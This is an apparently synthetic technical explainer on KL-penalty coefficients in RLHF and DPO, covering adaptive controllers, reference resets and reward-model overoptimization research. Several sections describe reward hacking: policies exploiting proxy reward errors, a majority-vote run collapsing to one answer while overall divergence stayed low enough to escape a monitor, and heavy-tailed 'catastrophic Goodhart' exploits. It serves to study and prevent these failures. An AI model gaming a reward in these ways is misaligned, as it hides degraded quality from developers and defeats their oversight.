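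| Shah and colleagues, 2025: asynchronous training | 0.005 | Score from an automatic check | Reward or loss, k1 or k3 | Sum over tokens |
| open-instruct, as described by Lambert | 0.05 | Not stated | Loss | Not stated |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026: mathematics without known answers | 0.005 | Standardized within groups of 8 | Loss, k3 | Sum over tokens |

Most of the apparent difference between Ye and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005 and the 0.1 in the first row, which is 20 times larger, comes from the length of the responses. Their responses could run to 3,072 tokens, while the news summaries had at most 75. At full length, one standard deviation of reward offsets 0.065 nats per token with the 0.005 coefficient and 0.13 with the 0.1 coefficient. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured the standard deviation over different sets of responses and used different estimators.

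### Where a summed penalty allows change

A summed penalty depends on the total divergence, wherever in the response it occurs. If the reward depends on only a few tokens, the policy may be able to gain most of the reward by changing only those tokens.

Ye and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the reward comes from a majority vote. The trainer samples several responses to a problem, finds the most common final answer and rewards the responses that give it. The reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so a policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum.

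They argue that the penalty favours reaching this state by changing only the answer tokens. Each token's k3 is zero where the policy matches the reference and positive elsewhere, so changes spread over a long chain of reasoning add up to a large penalty. If the reference would answer 1 with probability 0.02 whatever the reasoning, always answering 1 adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.02 at β = 0.005. Shifting 1,000 reasoning tokens by 0.1 nats each would add 100 nats, a penalty of 0.5.

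The argument compares changing the answer with changing all the reasoning, but a policy can also change a few decisive reasoning tokens. Suppose the reference reasons in one of two ways, equally often, and the first leads to the answer 1 nine times in ten and the second one time in ten. Forcing the answer to 1 while leaving the reasoning unchanged gives an average divergence of 1.20 nats. The smallest possible divergence for always answering 1 is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The policy achieves it by also choosing the first way of reasoning nine times in ten, and 0.37 of the 0.69 nats then come from the reasoning. Changing only the answer gives the smallest divergence when the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

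Their measurements are better evidence that the change concentrates on the answer. During majority-vote training, the divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended up answering 1 to nearly every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1, while its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The overall KL divergence remained low, so someone monitoring only that number could have missed the collapse.

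Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by removing the answer tokens from the update, leaving only the reasoning tokens. Training also remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual reward gradient. At half, performance gradually declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. These results show that direct reinforcement of the answer tokens drives the collapse, but not how much the penalty contributes, since rewarding a common answer would make its tokens more likely even with β = 0.

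## Controllers, schedules and reference resets that change the coefficient during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same fixed β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference, which made the trained models hard to compare. If one model earned more reward but also diverged further, the extra divergence alone might explain the difference. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it.

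### The original controller

At each update, the controller computes the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and changes the coefficient:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 12. The relative error is 1, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. The controller would make the same change at 7.2 nats or at 100. At 6.3 nats the error is 0.05, and β rises by 0.5 percent.

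Since β can rise by at most 2 percent per update, it needs at least about 35 updates to double and about 116 to increase tenfold. The style tasks used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. With one update per batch, β could double in less than 2 percent of the run.

Training usually starts at the reference, where the divergence is zero, so the first updates all lower β. Each one lowers it by the maximum 2 percent until the divergence reaches 4.8 nats. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to 13 percent of its initial value, so the initial value matters less than it would with a fixed coefficient.

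Software libraries usually express the gain of 0.1 through a parameter called the horizon. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* multiplies β by 1 + e · n/horizon, where n is the number of training steps since the last update. If each response counts as a step, a batch of 1,024 and a horizon of 10,240 give a gain of 0.1. Halving the batch size halves each change but doubles the number of updates, so β still adapts at about the same rate per response.

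The original PPO paper had already proposed an adaptive penalty in 2017. Lambert describes its rule as doubling or halving β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Like PPO's clipping, this rule measures change from the previous policy, so it limits each update but not the total distance from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues instead measured divergence from the fixed reference, so their target applied to the total change.

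### The controller as a search for a multiplier

As shown earlier, a KL budget has the same optimal policy as a penalty with the right β, which is the budget's Lagrange multiplier. To see how a controller finds that value, let K₀ be the budget and define

g(β) = β · K₀ + β log Z

The second term is the highest score that any policy can achieve on the penalized objective at that β. A policy's reward is its score plus β times its divergence, so no policy within the budget can have a reward above g(β). Each β therefore gives an upper limit on the reward, and the lowest of these limits is the reward that the best policy within the budget achieves. The slope of g is

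dg/dβ = K₀ − K(β)

where K(β) is the divergence of the tilted policy. Raising β lowers K(β), so g has a single minimum where the divergence equals the budget. To move towards it, one raises β when the divergence is above the budget and lowers β when it is below. The controller follows the same rule, although it changes β by a percentage and clips large errors.

In the earlier four-response example with a budget of 1 nat, g is 1.82 at β = 1 and 2.01 at β = 0.3. Its minimum is 1.69, at β = 0.645. The tilted policy for that β has an expected reward of 1.69 and a divergence of exactly 1 nat.

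A controller adjusts β to bring the divergence to a target, whereas a budget only sets an upper limit. If the reference gives the highest-reward responses half the probability on every prompt, a policy can achieve the maximum reward with 0.69 nats of divergence. With a target of 6 nats, the controller would keep lowering β even though further divergence could not increase the reward. The remaining divergence might then come from sampling noise or collapse onto a single response.

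### Solving for the temperature directly

Some reinforcement learning methods calculate the temperature instead of adjusting it through feedback. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), a robotics method from 2010, minimizes a function like g numerically at each iteration, using samples to estimate Z. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), from 2018, reweights sampled actions by solving a similar problem, then fits a network to the result under a second KL limit.

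Soft actor-critic rewards a policy for both its return and its entropy, with a temperature that sets the weight on entropy. A version that adjusts the temperature automatically is closer to feedback control. It takes small gradient steps that raise the temperature when entropy is below a target and lower it when entropy is above the target. With N possible actions, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals ln N minus the entropy, so setting a minimum entropy is equivalent to setting a maximum KL divergence from a uniform reference.

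If every reward doubles, the β that minimizes g doubles in the same iteration, while the clipped controller needs at least 35 updates to catch up. The weakness of solving for β directly is the estimate of Z, because reweighting 64 samples cannot represent a divergence above ln 64, or 4.2 nats. That is enough when the budget applies to one update and the samples come from the latest policy, but not for a 10-nat divergence from a fixed reference. The feedback controller needs only the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, which the trainer already computes for the penalty.

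### Lag and oscillation

A change in β affects the policy only through later training, and until then the controller keeps responding to the old error. The logarithm of β is roughly 0.1 times the sum of all past clipped errors, plus a constant, so this is integral control, although Ziegler and colleagues call their controller proportional. After a long period above the target, β is at its highest just as the divergence returns to the target, so the policy overshoots.

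A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the reference's rewards follow a normal distribution, so the optimal policy's divergence is proportional to 1/β², and each update moves the current policy's divergence 1 percent of the way to the optimal value for the current β. For small errors and a gain of 0.1, the divergence oscillates around the target with a period of about 140 updates, and each swing above or below the target is about 70 percent as large as the one before. Lowering the gain to 0.01 reduces that ratio to about 30 percent but lengthens the period to about 475 updates. Real policies do not adapt at a constant rate, so these numbers only illustrate the tradeoff between speed and stability.

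Engineers often handle overshoot with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Lambert credits Stooke and colleagues (2020) with applying full PID control to the penalty multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning.

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, used a version of it to train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers questions by zooming, tracking objects and reading text in images. The update is

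new β = β · [ 1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · (e − previous e) ]

where I is the running sum of errors, kept between −5 and 5. The target is 0.15 nats per token, inside a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20, and β must stay between 0.001 and 100. Zhou smooths the measured divergence before computing the error and switches off the last term for the first 100 steps, so that early jumps in the measurement do not disturb β.

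These gains are much larger than the original 0.1. If the smoothed divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.18 and earlier errors were zero, e is 0.2 and β rises by 9 percent, compared with 2 percent under the original rule. The three terms also act differently than in a textbook PID controller, because each update multiplies the previous β. The first term accumulates errors in log β. The second accumulates them again, which can worsen overshoot if I grows too large. The third term's contributions to log β add up to a multiple of the current error, so β can start to fall as soon as the divergence does.

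Zhou reports a median divergence of 0.16 nats per token and a 95th percentile of 0.19 while the model continued to learn from unlabelled test questions. A variant that learned from a plain majority vote had a median of 0.22 and a 95th percentile of 0.29. The two methods also combine the model's answers differently, so this comparison does not isolate the controller's effect. The reference in this phase was a moving average of the policy, so the permitted range limited recent change but not the total distance from the original model. Zhou also states that PID settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional updates, but gives no figures with that claim.

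### Bad measurements and changing rewards

A controller's estimate of the divergence can be noisy. Near the reference, the average log-ratio for a batch can even be negative. Clipping prevents a single bad batch from changing β by more than 2 percent. However, if estimates regularly miss the target by more than 20 percent, the controller responds mostly to whether they are too high or too low. It then holds the median estimate near the target, but the average divergence may be higher if a few batches have very large values.

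A persistent measurement error is more dangerous. If the program that generates responses drops unlikely tokens but the trainer scores the responses under the full distribution, the average log-ratio is no longer a KL divergence and could stay negative. The controller would then lower β at every update, and after 200 updates β would be 1.8 percent of its initial value. A minimum β, such as Zhou's 0.001, limits how far β can fall but does not correct the measurement.

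Refitting the reward model can also change the β needed to meet the KL target, because larger reward differences between likely responses require a larger β. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores after each refit using the reference policy's responses, which does not fix the scale of scores on other text. The controller eventually compensates, but if the reward differences grow, the penalty is too weak until then. The final β partly depends on the last reward model, so it is hard to interpret without the KL target.

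### Adjusting β in preference optimization

In DPO, a trainer can also vary β according to the data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best value depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. They started with dialogues whose preferred and rejected responses are close in quality, then made a second dataset with a larger gap by replacing the rejected responses with text from a small language model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on the original pairs lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent, but raising β on the second dataset improved it.

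Their method sets one coefficient for each batch:

β = β₀ · [ 1 + α · (M − M₀) ]

Here M is the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, as implied by the policy's own probabilities, and M₀ is a running average of M. The constant α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly β adjusts. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a gap 0.4 above the running average, β is 0.12. The method also prioritizes pairs with typical gaps, since a very large gap offers little information and a strongly negative one may come from a labelling error. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10 percent on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

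They set β by batch because separate values for each pair could make training unstable. Lee and colleagues nevertheless adjust it by pair in ε-DPO. They estimate how the policy would rank the two responses if β were slightly smaller or larger, using the earlier formula that combines the logits of the policy and the reference. If lowering β would separate the preferred response more clearly from the rejected one, they use β/(1 + ε) for that pair. If raising β would do so, they use β/(1 − ε). Otherwise, they leave β unchanged. The batch's average β becomes the starting value for the next batch.

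The calculation reuses logits that DPO already needs, so it requires no extra passes through either model. The choice of ε also limits each adjustment, which may explain why Lee and colleagues avoided the instability that Wu and colleagues described.

ε-DPO and β-DPO can move β in opposite directions. If the formula applied exactly to whole responses, the ε-DPO test would depend only on whether the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. When it does, ε-DPO lowers β to allow more change where the policy is learning the preference. β-DPO raises β when the policy's margin over the reference is unusually large, to guard against overfitting to easy pairs.

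Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO outperformed β-DPO and most other direct preference methods on chatbot benchmarks. In dialogue experiments, they also found a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than with TR-DPO, a DPO variant that periodically replaces the reference. These results support their rule in the settings they tested, but do not show that every dataset needs a lower β for well-separated pairs.

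### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy during training. The penalty immediately falls to zero, and divergence is then measured from the new reference. This weakens the total restraint on the policy even if β never changes.

Suppose each round reaches its optimum. The first round ends at a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so after i rounds

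π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i.

In the four-response example, one round at β = 10 moves the policy 0.003 nats from the reference. Ten rounds produce the β = 1 optimum, 0.38 nats from the original reference, and a hundred rounds produce the β = 0.1 optimum, at 4.60 nats. The total divergence grows faster than the sum of the divergences from each round because every round moves the policy in the same direction. A training log that reports only divergence from the latest reference would leave out most of this movement. As the number of rounds increases, the policy approaches the same limit as when β tends to zero.

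ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, made reference resets part of its training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets were originally meant to keep the KL term from dominating the reward, and were done once the reward had stagnated. Progress stops at the penalized optimum, but a reset lets training continue because the KL term barely penalizes small movements away from the new reference.

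### Resets compared with weaker penalties

If this were the only effect of resets, they should work no better than a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a strong reward model as the gold reward, trained a proxy reward model on preferences it had labelled, and trained policies on the proxy. In most runs, they replaced the reference every 200 gradient steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold reward model preferred to a reference summary.

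| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets were better in three of the four cases and made little difference in the other. For the smallest Pythia model, none of the range of fixed coefficients tested matched the gold reward that resets achieved. Keeping the original reference and using β/i in round i has the same theoretical optimum as resets. This schedule performed better than a fixed coefficient but worse than resets.

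The proxy reward behaved roughly as the theory predicts. After 1,200 steps, a run with β = 0.3 and resets reached a similar proxy reward to a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. Six full rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a coefficient of 0.05 without resets, slightly below the 0.06 used for comparison. The gold reward was much higher with resets.

The comparison is less exact because the trainer put the KL estimate in the loss, where the usual k3 estimator does not produce an exponential tilt. For a 0/1 reward and a reference that succeeds half the time, one round at a coefficient of 0.06 would settle at a failure rate of 2.9 percent, while five rounds at 0.3 would settle at 0.04 percent. Resets can therefore produce a stronger tilt than the formula suggests. But the proxy rewards were similar, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap in gold reward.

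### The gradient explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to where the policy ends each round. A reward model can have narrow peaks, where a small change to a response greatly raises its score without making it much better. They argue that long rounds tend to lead the policy away from such peaks towards flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. A reset then keeps the policy near the region it has reached, whereas a declining β with the original reference does not, because the penalty still pulls the policy towards the original model.

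Their theory formalizes why narrow peaks indicate errors. Suppose two responses are very similar, their true rewards differ by at most a, and the reward model gives them scores that differ by more than b, with b larger than a. The reward model must then predict the preference between them badly. Its expected log loss on such a pair exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · [ σ(b) − σ(a) ]²

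where σ is the logistic function, which converts a reward difference into a probability of preference. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the excess is at least 0.13 nats. The step from flat regions of parameter space to similar scores for similar responses assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the argument motivates the experiment but does not prove the result for text.

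During training with resets, the gradient's size rose sharply at the start of each round and fell after the reward had levelled off. The reward model's error on the policy's current responses also fell, as did the largest loss of reward among 32 random changes to the policy's parameters. These measurements fit the explanation, but all three could have fallen simply because the policy was settling. Longer rounds improved the trade-off between gold reward and divergence, but 400 steps per round took too much compute.

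A more direct test removed the KL penalty and penalized the squared size of the reward gradient instead. The method compares the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient after a small step, so it needs a second gradient calculation but no reference model. In one mathematics experiment, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

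A language model compared the trained policies' responses to general instructions from AlpacaFarm with reference responses. The table gives the policies' win rates in percent for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
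| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, which supports the claim that flatter regions help. Resets beat the ordinary KL penalty at only one size, so they did not reliably repeat their success on summaries. When the team repeated the full procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds, resets beat the KL penalty only in the run with the most accurate reward model, where they also beat the gradient penalty, by 42.4 to 40.2 percent.

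The gradient penalty also helped on GSM8K, where a program checked the answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.2 percent with it, 52.1 percent without regularization and 44.2 percent with a KL penalty. The team did not tune the coefficients for this experiment, so the KL penalty might do better at another β.

Resetting the reference did not help DPO in the same way. On the Reddit summaries, TR-DPO was slightly better than ordinary DPO for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for the two Pythia models. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets have less to correct in DPO because it has no separate reward model with narrow peaks.

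### Current practice

Most current training recipes use a small fixed β or no KL penalty. A fixed β is easier to reuse when every task gives a reward of 0 or 1, because the reward scale stays the same, whereas training a new reward model can change it. A KL target in nats per response is also awkward when responses grow longer during training, because it allows less and less divergence per token.

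The change is visible in TRL. Version 0.11.4 included an adaptive controller, which Lambert says the developers deleted in a later rewrite. TRL also removed its old PPO trainer and gave the name to its replacement, according to the release notes, *Major and breaking changes*. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists GRPO and DPO among the library's stable trainers, but not PPO. Other libraries still offer adaptive control. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the 2019 method, and OpenDILab's library offers both an adaptive and a fixed coefficient.

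## What the penalty does when the reward is a flawed measure

Training optimizes a learned reward model's score (the proxy reward), which stands in for a better measure of quality (the gold reward). If the proxy measured exactly what developers wanted, lowering β could only raise the expected quality of the optimal policy's responses. But the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justifies the KL penalty as a way to prevent this. Experiments since 2022 have tested whether a larger β protects gold reward, and the results are less favourable to the penalty than this reasoning suggests.

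### Where gold reward peaks

As shown earlier, a small increase in the tilt strength s = 1/β changes each response's probability at the rate π_s(y) · (r(y) − R), where r is now the proxy reward and R its average. Multiplying by the gold reward v(y) and summing over responses gives

d(expected gold reward)/ds = Cov(v, r)

where the covariance is under the current tilted policy. For the proxy itself the rate was a variance, which is never negative, but a covariance can change sign. Gold reward rises while the higher-scoring responses among those the policy now produces tend to be better, and it falls once they tend to be worse.

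Suppose the reward model in the four-response example scores A, B and C correctly but gives a 3 to D, which is nonsense. The gold rewards are then 0, 1, 2 and 0.

| β | Divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.60 | 3.00 | 0.0008 |

Average gold reward peaks at about 1.07 near β = 0.62 and is almost zero at β = 0.1. A policy that always gave C would have a gold reward of 2, but no value of β achieves this, because any β that makes C more likely than it is under the reference policy raises D's probability by a larger factor.

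Finding the peak requires some gold scores. Wang and colleagues use a small sample of them to set the tilt by gradient ascent on the estimated gold reward. Sometimes the estimate keeps improving as the tilt grows, so no finite value is best. They can then add a penalty on the weights to keep the weights from diverging.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of gold reward in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using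 either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, and constants a and b fitted for each proxy, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy was approximately

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The paper calls these constants α and β, but they are unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold that far, the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-n and at e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning.

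Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails close to the initial policy. They kept it because a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, while a barely changed in the reinforcement learning runs, so a larger proxy mainly postponed the decline. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

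Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. A KL budget that works for one method can therefore be wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms optimize, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-chosen change can greatly alter behaviour.

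### The penalty as early stopping

Almost all of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. At a given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the run without a penalty, but no higher gold reward. The higher proxy reward fits the theory, since the penalty discourages changes that add divergence without adding reward. A larger β made the divergence level off sooner, so the policy stopped at an earlier point on the same gold curve.

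At each divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not, measurably, the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, the team left it out of their other experiments.

Stopping early is still useful if training would otherwise pass the peak in gold reward. But saving checkpoints and choosing one can give the same result, and both approaches need a measure of gold reward to find the right place to stop. Using checkpoints also takes less compute, because one unpenalized run passes through many divergences, whereas trying several coefficients takes several runs.

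Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings, and their sweep covered only one policy size and one reward model size. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's divergence from its starting point, and they could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The gold curve can also change with the training method, since resetting the reference policy improved it in some experiments by Ackermann and colleagues.

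### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

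As β fell and the divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower at the same β, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimization.

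The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate as KL grows, but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

A strong penalty also had a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. Length predicted it better in models with smaller KL budgets and in smaller models. They suggest that a policy with little capacity to change relies on simple features of the data. If so, a larger β could make a bias towards long answers a bigger part of what the policy learns, even though it keeps the total change small.

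They also explain how a DPO policy can drift towards responses that nobody has compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and two labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also keeps them equal minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives nearly all its probability to C, which appears in no label. In DPO, β multiplies the change in the log-odds of A over B, which is zero for all these policies, so no value of β favours the policy closest to the reference. The explicit KL penalty in reinforcement learning would penalize the move to C, so the same coefficient gives weaker protection outside the data in DPO.

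### How much divergence the preference data support

More preference data should make a proxy safer to optimize, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. A policy that learns from M comparisons and has a budget of K nats satisfies

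gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the square-root bound described earlier. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best the policy finds the best of the 2pM, and the highest of N normal rewards averages at most σ · √(2 ln N) above the mean.

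Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. When K and p√M are large, this dataset allows a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, even if the labels are noisy.

They conclude that the KL budget should be roughly ln(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons, that is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 nats if p = 0.01. Ten times as much data raises the budget by only 2.3 nats. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising pM to about its fourth power.

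To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses from a fixed model for each of 128 test prompts, then selected or reweighted them to imitate best-of-n and the tilted policy without training any policies. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any optimization strength they tried.

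A linear function of √(ln M) explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in this peak with noiseless labels. With random labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95 to 96 percent. Functions proportional to M or √M fit much worse. Using ln M without the square root fit almost as well, explaining 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy with best-of-n, compared with 99.2 percent for √(ln M). The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) grows only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range.

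There is less evidence for the budget rule than for the effect of data. The fits relate M to the peak gain but not to the divergence at the peak, and the value of p for real prompts is unknown. With 8,192 samples, best-of-n cannot reach a divergence above about 8 nats.

The theorem also does not imply that exceeding the budget lowers gold reward. In the construction, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy and gold rewards are equal. A larger budget cannot reduce either one, though divergence beyond the limit brings no further gain. The decline in real experiments comes from reward models that extrapolate badly from their data, which the theorem does not cover.

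### Heavy-tailed errors

An imperfect proxy may have small errors on most responses and very large errors on a few. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can limit the damage these errors cause. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the reference has a proxy reward above t. The proxy reward is heavy-tailed, in the sense used earlier, if e^(at) · F(t) grows without bound as t increases, for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any chosen reward level and any positive divergence limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a divergence below that limit.

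To construct such a policy, choose a desired gain c and a high threshold t. Give all the responses that score above t a total probability of c/t, and the rest the remaining probability, keeping the reference's proportions within each group. The high-scoring responses then add at least about c to the average proxy reward. For large t the divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F(t) )

For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The table shows the divergence for a gain of about 10 when F(t) = 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when F(t) = e^(−t), which is not.

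| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it under the new policy | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99,999 times in 100,000. If gold reward is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², the square-root bound limits its gain to less than 0.025σ, while the proxy reward rises by 10. Since c can be any number, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the penalized objective for any β, with almost no gain in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

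The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. In the last row of the table, the reference produces a response above the threshold once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a training run that samples from it would almost certainly never produce one. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalized training, proxy reward and divergence would more likely grow together, and gold reward might perhaps increase too. They are more worried about a controller that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Such a controller limits gold reward, but the policy can still gain proxy reward by making its occasional exploits more extreme. They support this concern with an informal model, not a proof.

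### When the error has thin tails

The outcome is much better when error and gold reward are independent and both have thin enough tails. The factor exp(r/β) in the tilted policy then splits into exp(v/β) · exp(error/β), so the distribution of gold reward is tilted exactly as it would be if the proxy had no error. Gold reward therefore rises as β falls, although some of the divergence from the reference only increases the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if gold reward has no upper limit under the reference, it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

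Gao and colleagues reached a similar result for proxies with independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of each increase in proxy reward, equal to the variance of gold reward divided by the sum of that variance and the noise's variance. But gold reward fell in their experiments, so the errors must have been of another kind. They attribute this mainly to reward models failing on text unlike their training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error was not independent of gold reward, but don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

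Gold reward can collapse even without a heavy-tailed error if the error depends on gold reward. In the four-response example, the error is bounded, at 3 for D and 0 for the others, and gold reward still collapses. Optimization can also fail when the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a case where gold reward is normally distributed and errors are large only when gold reward is between −1 and 1. The very highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so selecting for them cannot push the average gold reward much above 1.

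They tested two public reward models for heavy tails, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The evidence from Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found none that would raise the average reward much for a small increase in divergence. Producing the best sequence 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

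These results make the catastrophic case unlikely for those models, but thin-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of thin-tailed errors. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

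### Changing the penalty

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case, since no response can then have an extreme score. But bounding can introduce an error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If the developer clipped its reward, the agent would have no more incentive to avoid ruinous losses than large ones.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

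χ²(π, π_ref) = average over the reference's responses of ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )²

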